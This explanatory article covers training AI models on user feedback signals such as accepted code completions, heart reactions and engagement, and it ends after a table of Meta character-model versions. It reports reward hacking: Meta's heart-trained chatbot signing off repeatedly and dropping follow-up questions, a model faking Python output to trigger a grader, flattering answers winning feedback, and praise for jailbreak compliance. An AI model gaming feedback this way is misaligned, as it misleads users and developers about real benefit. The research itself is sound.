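# Training AI on User Acceptance and Engagement: Feedback as a Noisy Measure of What Users Do

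## What it means to train a model on its users' feedback

Training on user feedback means adjusting an AI model according to what its users do after it answers them. Developers log signals from ordinary use (a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion, a conversation that goes on for another ten minutes), turn them into scores, and change the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Chatbots, coding assistants and video platforms all use versions of this method. Older methods train a language model to imitate existing text or to learn from people paid to compare answers. Here the users provide the scores, mostly without meaning to, and the logs are only a rough measure of what they went on to do. Much of the difficulty is in knowing whether the logs also measure what helped the users.

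### One accepted line of code

A programmer types half a line, the coding assistant suggests a completion, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Over the next ten minutes, the programmer may build on the line, rewrite it or delete it.

This episode has three parts that are easy to confuse. The *user action* is what the programmer then does with the output, which here means keeping the code and using it. The *feedback signal* is what the company logs and trains on, in this case the key press. The *user benefit* is how much the output helped the programmer, in the programmer's own considered judgement. For most people writing code, the benefit is getting working software sooner, which no log records.

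Pressing Tab is also something the user does, but it is a small action whose record is used to measure the larger one. How well it does so depends partly on engineering details. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a write-up from a reinforcement learning software project, describes an editor plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. The plugin therefore reports a rejection even if the programmer is still considering the suggestion after ten seconds.

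Early figures from GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant of this kind, show that developers often change code soon after accepting it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched four weeks of usage data to survey answers from 2,047 developers. The developers accepted about 27 percent of the completions they saw. On average, 64 percent of a developer's accepted completions were unchanged after thirty seconds, and 46 percent after ten minutes. The ten-minute figure rises to 76 percent if completions with small edits are included, so many of the changes were minor. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a tool that completes scripts for automating computer systems. Users accepted 65.9 percent of suggestions, but accepted only 49.1 percent without then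 deleting or heavily rewriting them.

In the Copilot data, whether developers kept a completion was no better a guide to its benefit than whether they accepted it. A developer's acceptance rate correlated only weakly with self-reported productivity, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. The share of accepted completions that lasted ten minutes unchanged did not correlate with reported productivity at all. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template worth reworking can help more than a correct but obvious line. However, the survey answers are opinions, and the same paper cites a study in which developers spoke well of Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

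Acceptance can understate or overstate a suggestion's value. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a rejected suggestion can still remind the programmer of the right function name. An accepted suggestion may still need checking, since *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that developers often accept a snippet and put off verifying it. Ziegler and colleagues describe the extreme case of a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80 percent of suggestions unprompted, and who is probably no more productive for it.

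### Policy, reward and reward model

The usual tool for training on such signals is reinforcement learning. The model under training is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible output *y* a probability in each situation *x*, written π(*y* | *x*). For the coding assistant, *x* is the code around the cursor and *y* is the suggestion. The *reward* is a number attached to an output in a situation, say 1 if the programmer presses Tab and 0 if not. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for its average over the programmers who might see that suggestion. Training adjusts the policy to raise

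Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*),

averaged over the situations that come up in use.

Engineers can't sum over every possible output, so they work from samples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, the trainers rate them according to the reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

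Suppose that at some point in a file the assistant can propose either a short closing line or a whole function, and it proposes each half the time. Programmers accept the short line 40 percent of the time and the function 20 percent of the time. If the reward is 1 for an accepted proposal and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. Proposing the short line nine times in ten raises the average to 0.38, so training makes the assistant propose it more often. This happens even if the function saves an hour each time someone accepts it and the short line saves two seconds, because the reward doesn't measure time saved.

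According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that users accept and retain. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that cutting every suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would turn one acceptance into two.

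User feedback can enter this loop in two ways. One is through a *reward model*, a second model that engineers train to estimate the probability that a user will accept a suggestion. They train it on a large set of logged suggestions, each with its context and a label for whether the user accepted it. The reward model's estimate then serves as the reward. The policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy's weights in small steps, as described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model of this kind, built at Meta from the heart reactions that users leave on chatbot messages.

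The other approach uses live feedback directly as the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model on whether users accept the suggestions it shows.

A reward model can score millions of outputs that no user has seen, which makes training cheap, but the policy learns from any mistakes in the model's predictions. Training on live feedback avoids these prediction errors, but developers must show every output to a real person and collect new feedback as the policy changes. With either method, the reward is based on the feedback signal, so it reflects any mismatch between that signal and the user's action behind it.

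User feedback is usually only part of the reward. OpenAI says it weighs several factors, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another signal.

### Explicit and implicit signals

The signals fall into two groups according to why the user produces them. *Explicit* feedback is what a user gives in order to express an opinion, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer. *Implicit* feedback is a by-product of doing something else, such as clicking a link, copying an answer, continuing a conversation or returning the next day. The Tab press is implicit, because the programmer presses it to get the code. Usage varies in borderline cases. For example, Han and colleagues call their heart reactions implicit, although a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

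Explicit feedback is fairly easy to interpret but very scarce. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that users of an internal Google coding assistant rated 0.6 percent of turns. At Meta, roughly one message in a thousand gets a heart. Surveys also get few responses. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, report a response rate of around 2 percent on a Google recommendation platform. Chang and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that asking for feedback frequently can lower the satisfaction it is meant to measure.

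Users give implicit feedback without doing anything extra, and there is far more of it than explicit feedback. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions of a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 presses of the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated queries and 4,773 rephrased ones.

Implicit feedback has to be interpreted. A user who shares an answer may admire it or be complaining about it, as Hong and colleagues observe. Follow-up messages contain more information, but someone has to extract it. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of developers' next messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, roughly thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings. The model's labels matched human readers' in 75 percent of a checked sample. Even when a signal can be extracted, a model may not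 learn much from it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up complaints in training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Some researchers look for signals that users give even less deliberately. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of paid participants reading chatbot answers. A reward model that used these features was right 64 percent of the time about which of two answers a reader preferred, compared with 55 percent when it used the text alone. The gain is real, but the text-only model was only slightly better than chance (50 percent), and the sample of crowd workers was small.

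### From clicks to conversations

Most of this happened with recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or article, before it happened with chatbots. The formal set-up is the same. In the Google system that Christakopoulou and colleagues describe, the policy gives each item a probability based on the user's history, and the reward has to come from proxies such as clicks and viewing time.

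Clicks were the natural first choice of feedback. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* calls click-through rate the field's gold standard but says that optimising it promotes clickbait. In 2012 YouTube shifted its recommendations from videos that people clicked on and abandoned towards videos they kept watching. Watch time was also flawed. PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, reports a YouTube director's example of a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million survey answers with viewing records and found that people who had watched the same proportion of an item differed widely in how satisfied they were.

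Chatbot makers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against that model. The raters' labels are careful but expensive, because contractors may have to rank tens of thousands of responses for a single system. Han and colleagues also object that annotators work from written guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Users' own reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they bear on whether people will come back, which is what a consumer company most wants to know.

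An early large-scale test of the idea came from Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that they had tuned on novels. They used the app's logs to label each reply by whether the user sent another message after it and whether the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A much smaller model, the reward model, learned to predict those labels. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. The reward model was used only to select replies, not to update the chatbot's weights as in reinforcement learning.

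The researchers ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a live product, and followed groups of new users for thirty days. They measured retention, the share of users still active on day thirty, relative to a version without a reward model. Retention rose by 12.1 percent when the system chose replies likely to draw another message, by 24.7 percent when it chose replies that users were unlikely to regenerate, and by 30.3 percent when it combined the two criteria. Each figure has a margin of about 4.5 points.

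Conversation length rose by 23.6 percent with the first criterion and by only 3.6 percent with the second, so the criterion that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. That may hold for entertainment, but not for other products. In the Google coding assistant, conversations with a negative tone ran to about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Length also depends on more than the quality of the replies. On Chai, an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 percent.

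Retention is also a user action. The Chai experiment showed that training on feedback from logs could change what people did a month later, which was a strong result for 2023 and for such small models. The experiment did not measure whether the extra conversation was good for users.

The practice has since moved into mainstream products. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on interaction data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out, including the outputs they accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported meaningful improvements, but the only one it specified was a higher acceptance rate.

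## How a user's action becomes a signal, and when the noise matters

Suppose a company wants to know how often people follow its chatbot's advice. It can't see what they do after closing the app, but it can log a thumbs-up. Only a minority of the people who follow the advice press the button, and a few others press it to be polite and then ignore the advice.

Let *p* be the chance that a user follows the advice, *h* the chance of a thumbs-up from someone who does, and *f* the chance of a thumbs-up from someone who doesn't. The share of users who leave a thumbs-up is then

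*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*h* − *f*)*p*.

This rises with *p* whenever *h* is larger than *f*. In that case, if *h* and *f* don't vary between answers, the answer that more people follow also gets more thumbs-ups, even if nearly everyone ignores the button.

If *h* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, an answer that 40 percent of users follow gets a thumbs-up 15 percent of the time, and one that 60 percent follow gets a thumbs-up 20 percent of the time. The logged gap is five points and the real gap is twenty, but the better answer still scores higher. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes roughly ten times as many users.

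A third answer flatters the user. People follow it no more often than the first answer, so *p* stays at 0.4, but they enjoy reading it, which raises *h* to 0.50 and *f* to 0.10. Its signal rate is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.26, the highest of the three. This ranking is wrong because the error in the signal depends on the output, so collecting more feedback will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. (An output can also raise *p* itself by influencing the user, which is a separate problem.)

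### Random error mostly costs time

Most experiments on this question replace users with automatic graders of code or arithmetic, so that researchers know the right answers and can control how often the grader errs. The formula still applies if *p* is the share of right answers, *h* is the chance that the grader rewards a right answer, and *f* is the chance that it rewards a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what *h* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's index, does to training. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If *b* is the share of wrong answers, their simplified model gives

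d*b*/d*t* = −*η* · (*h* − *f*)/*σ* · *b*²(1 − *b*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *h* − *f* can change sign, so it alone sets the direction. When it is positive, wrong answers die out, more slowly if the noise is heavy. When it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a model with three billion parameters on Python tasks with artificial noise, and found the same turning point at zero.

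Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise a coding model tolerates in its training rewards. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers inverted all the rewards in a group together with a set probability. The average score was 0.89 without noise. It fell by less than 0.01 with noise of up to 20 percent and by about 0.02 at 30 percent, then dropped sharply at 40 percent. With so few runs, the true loss at 20 percent could be nearly 0.03. Training tolerates some noise because the correct groups outweigh the inverted ones, which push the model in exactly the wrong direction. If a fifth of the groups are inverted, the average push is still 60 percent of the original.

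In both studies the added noise did not depend on what the model wrote. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such noise with errors that followed a pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on decimal sums with a grader that gave full credit to any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving well short of what clean training achieved. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code with an invented result underneath, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

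Random noise in the same set-up only slowed training. A grader that wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models could drop the format and keep the arithmetic. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Training could collapse even when the grader rewarded very few wrong answers at the start, because the model makes such errors common by learning to trigger them.

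Errors that depend on the output are not always worse than random ones. In simulated robot-control tasks, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped preference labels for pairs of movements that differed greatly. A noise-filtering algorithm handled these errors better than uniform noise on one robot, but worse on another when the noise was heavy. The dangerous errors are those a policy can exploit for reward, as with flattery in the example above.

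### Where output-dependent error comes from

Real feedback has many errors of this kind, and Meta found several in its own signals. One error comes from treating silence as disapproval. Nam and colleagues observe that users who get a bad answer often have to write again to get a better one, while users who get a good answer don't have to praise it. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn in about a hundred chatbot conversations and found that complaints and corrections were frequent in the later turns but praise was rare. If developers count silence as failure, they penalise answers that solved the problem so completely that the user left.

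How often users give feedback also depends on the task. People copy factual answers they like into documents, but they rarely copy replies from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed them. A reward model trained on copying in both settings will tend to score factual prose highly and friendly conversation poorly. Comparing only answers to the same request, as GRPO does, removes some of this bias, but it doesn't help when one answer looks more copyable than another, for example because it contains a table.

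Users also differ in how closely their signals track their actions. When a company averages over everyone, each person's action counts in proportion to that person's *h* − *f*, so the people whose signals track their actions most closely have the most influence. Microsoft Research cites evidence that older adults click on clickbait more often, so a system built to maximise clicks will show them more of it. Its method, IGL-P, learns how different people express satisfaction, and did better than a hand-designed reward in Windows Spotlight, a Microsoft product that recommends images. The method assumes that each person reacts to all content in the same way, and flattery would break that assumption.

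Theorists have had to loosen such assumptions gradually. The first work on interaction-grounded learning (2021), the approach behind IGL-P, assumed that feedback depends only on whether the user is satisfied. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets feedback depend on the output too, but not on the situation. According to *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024), feedback that depends on the situation is ubiquitous in real applications.

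Ratings come disproportionately from people with strong reactions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system in which the plain average of ratings gave a quality score of 34 percent, while a statistical correction gave an estimate of 83 percent. A gap that large would arise if dissatisfied users were nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating. Such a bias makes the average an unreliable measure of quality, but it wouldn't change the ranking of two answers if it affected both equally. In that system, however, the bias differed between types of interaction by a factor of more than 28.

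Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections on a public dataset, using simulated ratings and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was off by 4 to 13, but only after they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-downs outweigh thumbs-ups. Without those figures, every version was off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates produce the same counts.

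Users sometimes praise a model for doing something its developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read the conversations, they saw users thanking the model for complying with improper requests. In conversations from LMSYS, a site where people test chatbots against each other, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules.

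The layout of the screen and the timing of the log can also distort a signal. Chang and colleagues showed people two answers side by side and found that they read the left one faster and concentrated on different parts of it. RLinf describes an editor plugin with a ten-second cut-off, which lowers *h* especially for long suggestions, because a whole function takes longer to read than a closing line.

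### Separating preference from propensity

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to train a reward model on a log that contains only positive signals and silence. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats each logged signal, such as a copy, as a product:

signal = preference × propensity, or *Y* = *Y*\* × *T*.

Here *Y*\* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and *T* is 1 if, on this occasion, the user would copy an answer they liked. A copy appears only when both are 1. The two hidden values give four groups, and we can identify only the group where both are 1 from the log.

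Two small neural networks estimate the hidden values. Both take their input from the same language model, whose weights stay fixed. One network estimates *a*, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates *t*, the feedback propensity. Suppose that for some answer *a* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.3. Users should then copy it 18 percent of the time, and the method divides the other 82 percent among the remaining groups:

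| Group | Likes the answer | Would copy | Log | Share of uncopied cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | copy | none |
| Negative and active | no | yes | nothing | 0.12 / 0.82 = 15% |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | nothing | 0.42 / 0.82 = 51% |
| Negative and passive | no | no | nothing | 0.28 / 0.82 = 34% |

These shares become training labels. Ordinary training would count the uncopied answer as entirely negative, but ImplicitRM's preference network counts it as 51 percent positive and 49 percent negative. In general the network minimises the average of

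−*w* log *a* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *a*),

where *w* is 1 for a copied answer and *a*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *at*) for an uncopied one. The propensity network has a matching objective, which in this example counts the case as 15 percent active and 85 percent passive. Each training step computes the shares from the current estimates, holds them fixed while updating both networks, and then repeats. After training, the preference network serves as the reward model.

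Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one developers would compute if they knew every user's true preference. The proof requires the estimated shares to match the true probabilities, which is hard to achieve because developers can learn only the product of *a* and *t* from the log. If *a* were 0.3 and *t* were 0.6, users would again copy 18 percent of the time, but an uncopied answer would count as 15 percent positive instead of 51. Exchanging *a* and *t* throughout the two objectives also leaves the equations unchanged. Developers therefore can't tell from copies alone whether an answer is well liked but few people bother to copy it, or less liked but readily copied. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem with thumbs ratings and needed outside information to solve it.

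On three public datasets, Wang and colleagues report that ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 percent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12, 15 and 55 percent for a reward model that treated silence as disapproval. The best competing method on each dataset reached 28, 48 and 75 percent, so existing techniques already achieved most of the gain. Both halves of the method contributed. On the third dataset, ImplicitRM's figure fell from 79 to 68 percent when the researchers ruled out satisfied but silent users, and to 65 percent when they froze the propensity network.

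They also used the reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to refuse harmful requests. Its safety score on HarmBench, a standard test, was 0.84 with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best competing method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

These experiments used simulated user feedback. The researchers started from datasets that already had quality or safety labels and hid some of the positive ones. Whether a simulated user acts depends on the true label and chance, but not on the task or the wording of the answer. The simulation therefore leaves out the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivates the method. It also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike, which sets *f* to zero. ImplicitRM may work on real logs, but these experiments don't test the most damaging kind of error.

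### Getting more out of each reaction

Developers can also look for signals that every user produces, such as the mouse movements and gaze that Chang and colleagues recorded. The mouse data was more useful. Leaving it out lowered the reward model's accuracy from 64 to 61 percent, while leaving out the gaze data lowered it only to 63 percent.

Chang and colleagues then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini grade the answers from 1 to 10. Training on text-only predictions raised the average grade by 0.12, and training on mouse-based predictions by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though that reward model was slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect the model had fitted noise in the gaze recordings.

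The error in mouse data also depends on the output. The pointer follows the eyes closely when an answer is long enough to scroll but only weakly when it is short, so the same pointer movement is better evidence of reading in a long answer. A policy could exploit this by writing longer answers. In this experiment, answers became about 11 percent shorter, but the models went through only one round of training. The method also lacks a main advantage of a reward model, because it can't score an answer until a person has read it while their mouse movements are recorded.

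Feedback in users' follow-up messages is hard even to identify. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly classified messages as praise, complaint or neither only 55 percent of the time in fully labelled conversations. Training two small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones raised some test scores and lowered others. Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers and trained on the rewrites. That helped, but on the harder test, training on rewrites of randomly chosen answers helped slightly more. Most of the benefit on that test probably came from the stronger model rather than the complaints.

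### Sincere thanks for a failed task

Errors in reading feedback can build up when a model keeps learning from its own work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, some as long as a year, all with simulated users. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

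Kongsilp replaced that judge with a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result. When users were polite about failure, which raised *f* in the formula, three of five runs collapsed on the first day. Each of those three had learned from between one and three failed attempts that ended in remarks such as "thank you so much for trying to help me".

An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. The share of give-ups and polite complaints that it mistook for success fell from 15.8 to 1.0 percent, and four of five runs stayed close to the ideal for two weeks. But the stricter reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty for the judge that had access to the outcome. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, although nearly everything they had learned from was correct, and Kongsilp doesn't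 know why.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence because every run starts at about the same level. In seven runs with a reaction-reading judge, the model trained on a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3.

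In the last experiment, simulated customers asked a customer service agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see the database that held the result. Before any training, the reader found approval after 6 percent of successful airline tasks and 30 percent of failed ones. This makes *h* − *f* negative, and Rad and colleagues predict that training then makes a model worse. Over thirty days of learning from these reactions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 25 to 2 percent success on airline tasks, while the same model trained on true outcomes rose from 28 to 35 percent. Retail tasks fit the theory less well. There, *h* − *f* was positive at the start, but success still fell from 11 to 3 percent. It also fell with true outcomes, from 11 to 6 percent, and differences this small are within the test's margin of error.

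Four-fifths of the conversations that the agents learned from were failures. Interpreting the simulated customers' reactions more accurately wouldn't have solved this problem, because their thanks were sincere and they didn't know that the task had failed. Real customers may be more or less polite than simulated ones. Similarly, a programmer who accepts a suggestion before running it may not know whether it works.

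## Reward models that predict users' reactions: two production systems at Meta

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users or artificial noise. Meta has published detailed accounts of two systems that learned from real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a reward model for heart reactions on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and five user signals that the team tried as rewards. Both teams found that their reward models had learned user habits that had little to do with answer quality.

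### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared how well hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on a person's first day predicted whether that person would still use Meta AI in the second week. After adjusting for how heavily people used the chatbot on day one, they found that a heart ratio ten percentage points higher went with 8 percent higher odds of staying. For thumbs-ups the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs-downs 7 percent lower.

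These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay. People who come for companionship may both leave more hearts and return more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that only about 0.1 percent of messages receive.

To get enough positive examples, the team built a training set of one million messages, 10 percent of which had hearts. At the natural rate, it would take about a hundred million messages to get those 100,000 hearts. Raising the share of positives inflates the predicted probabilities but preserves their order, which is enough for choosing between answers.

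Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user gave the response a heart or 0 if not. The zeros therefore include answers that users liked without reacting. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to handle this problem. The reward model, called P[Love], is an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It outputs the probability that a response will get a heart, rather than predicting the next word.

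Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt, whereas hearts come from unrelated conversations. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs.

On new conversations, P[Love] scored a message that received a heart higher than one that didn't in 85 percent of random pairings. Part of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, because hearts are more common in emotional chats and personal writing. A second test avoids this problem by using the same 10,000 prompts for ten model versions. The team compared the average score of each version's responses with the change in heart rate when that version went live, and found a correlation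 of 0.95. With only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, but that would still be useful for spotting a version that users will like less.

The correlation shows that P[Love] predicts hearts, which are only a proxy for benefit. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to increase hearts, so the test couldn't show how a policy trained that way would behave.

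### Adding hearts to the reward

The team then trained a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards. Two came from reward models that learned from paid annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the third was P[Love]. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model generated four responses to every prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. A penalty limited how far the model could drift from its starting point.

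Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 throughout. Only the weight on hearts varied:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

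The rates of heart reactions come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The margin of error on this 28 percent gain is about plus or minus nine percentage points. The moderate version's gain has a similar margin, so the low end of its range is just above zero. The real margins are probably wider, because these were calculated as if every prompt were independent, and one person often sends several.

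Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4 and 16 percent, but percentages mean little here because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry method, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>).

If the published scores are on that scale, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. This loss is modest, but it affects answers in general, while the gain is 280 extra hearts per million messages.

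The team chose hearts because they correlated with retention, but reported only the A/B test's effect on hearts. The earlier correlation gives little reason to expect a large effect on retention. If the heart ratio means hearts per message and the link with retention is causal, a rise from 0.100 to 0.128 percent would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent.

Optimizing for hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so P[Love] gave low scores even to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

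### The farewell hack

The most visible side effect was that the chatbot kept saying goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a good day and signed off, and did so again after each further message. In another high-scoring response, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message. A user who leaves on good terms tends both to prompt a goodbye and to leave a heart, so the farewell itself may not be what the user liked. P[Love] takes the earlier conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that farewells belong at the end. But the logs probably contained few unprompted farewells, and so little evidence of how users react to them.

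Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user mentions having a bad day. The baseline offers to listen and ends by asking what's on the user's mind. The response that P[Love] scored higher leaves out the question, says that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. A user who wanted to talk might well find this response less helpful.

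The farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million than the baseline. If those messages drew hearts at twice the usual rate, they added only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from a change in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may have enjoyed the new tone, which makes the change harder to classify as reward hacking.

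Han and colleagues classify only the aggressive version as visibly hacking the reward, because the moderate one didn't repeat its farewells. The moderate version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. A lower weight reduced the distortion but didn't remove its cause. They suggest counting hearts only when a response already scores well on helpfulness, which should still allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

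### Fifteen versions of a character model

The *CharacterFlywheel* product lets people create AI characters and chat with them, mainly for entertainment and company. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement, which they measured in week-long A/B tests. *Engagement breadth* is the share of the test period in which a user is active, averaged over all users. *Engagement depth* is total activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at all.

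Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive users. Suppose sixty people send an average of ten messages each, and then ten of them who send only two each stop using the product. Depth rises from 10 to 11.6 although nobody is sending more. Breadth would fall, so a version that raises both gives better evidence of increased engagement than one that raises depth alone.

The team trained models to predict five signals: another message from the user within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. The main reward instead came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' judgements of which of two responses was more engaging. Nie and colleagues explain that they could control the quality of the annotations, whereas the logged signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

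For each new version, the team collected recent conversations, retrained the reward models, trained the chat model against them and tested the result on users. It also calculated a *win rate*, how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's for the same prompt. A win rate of 50 percent means no change. The team trained one reward model on annotated conversations with the public and another on conversations with staff and contractors. The table shows the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, each compared with the version then in use.

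| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

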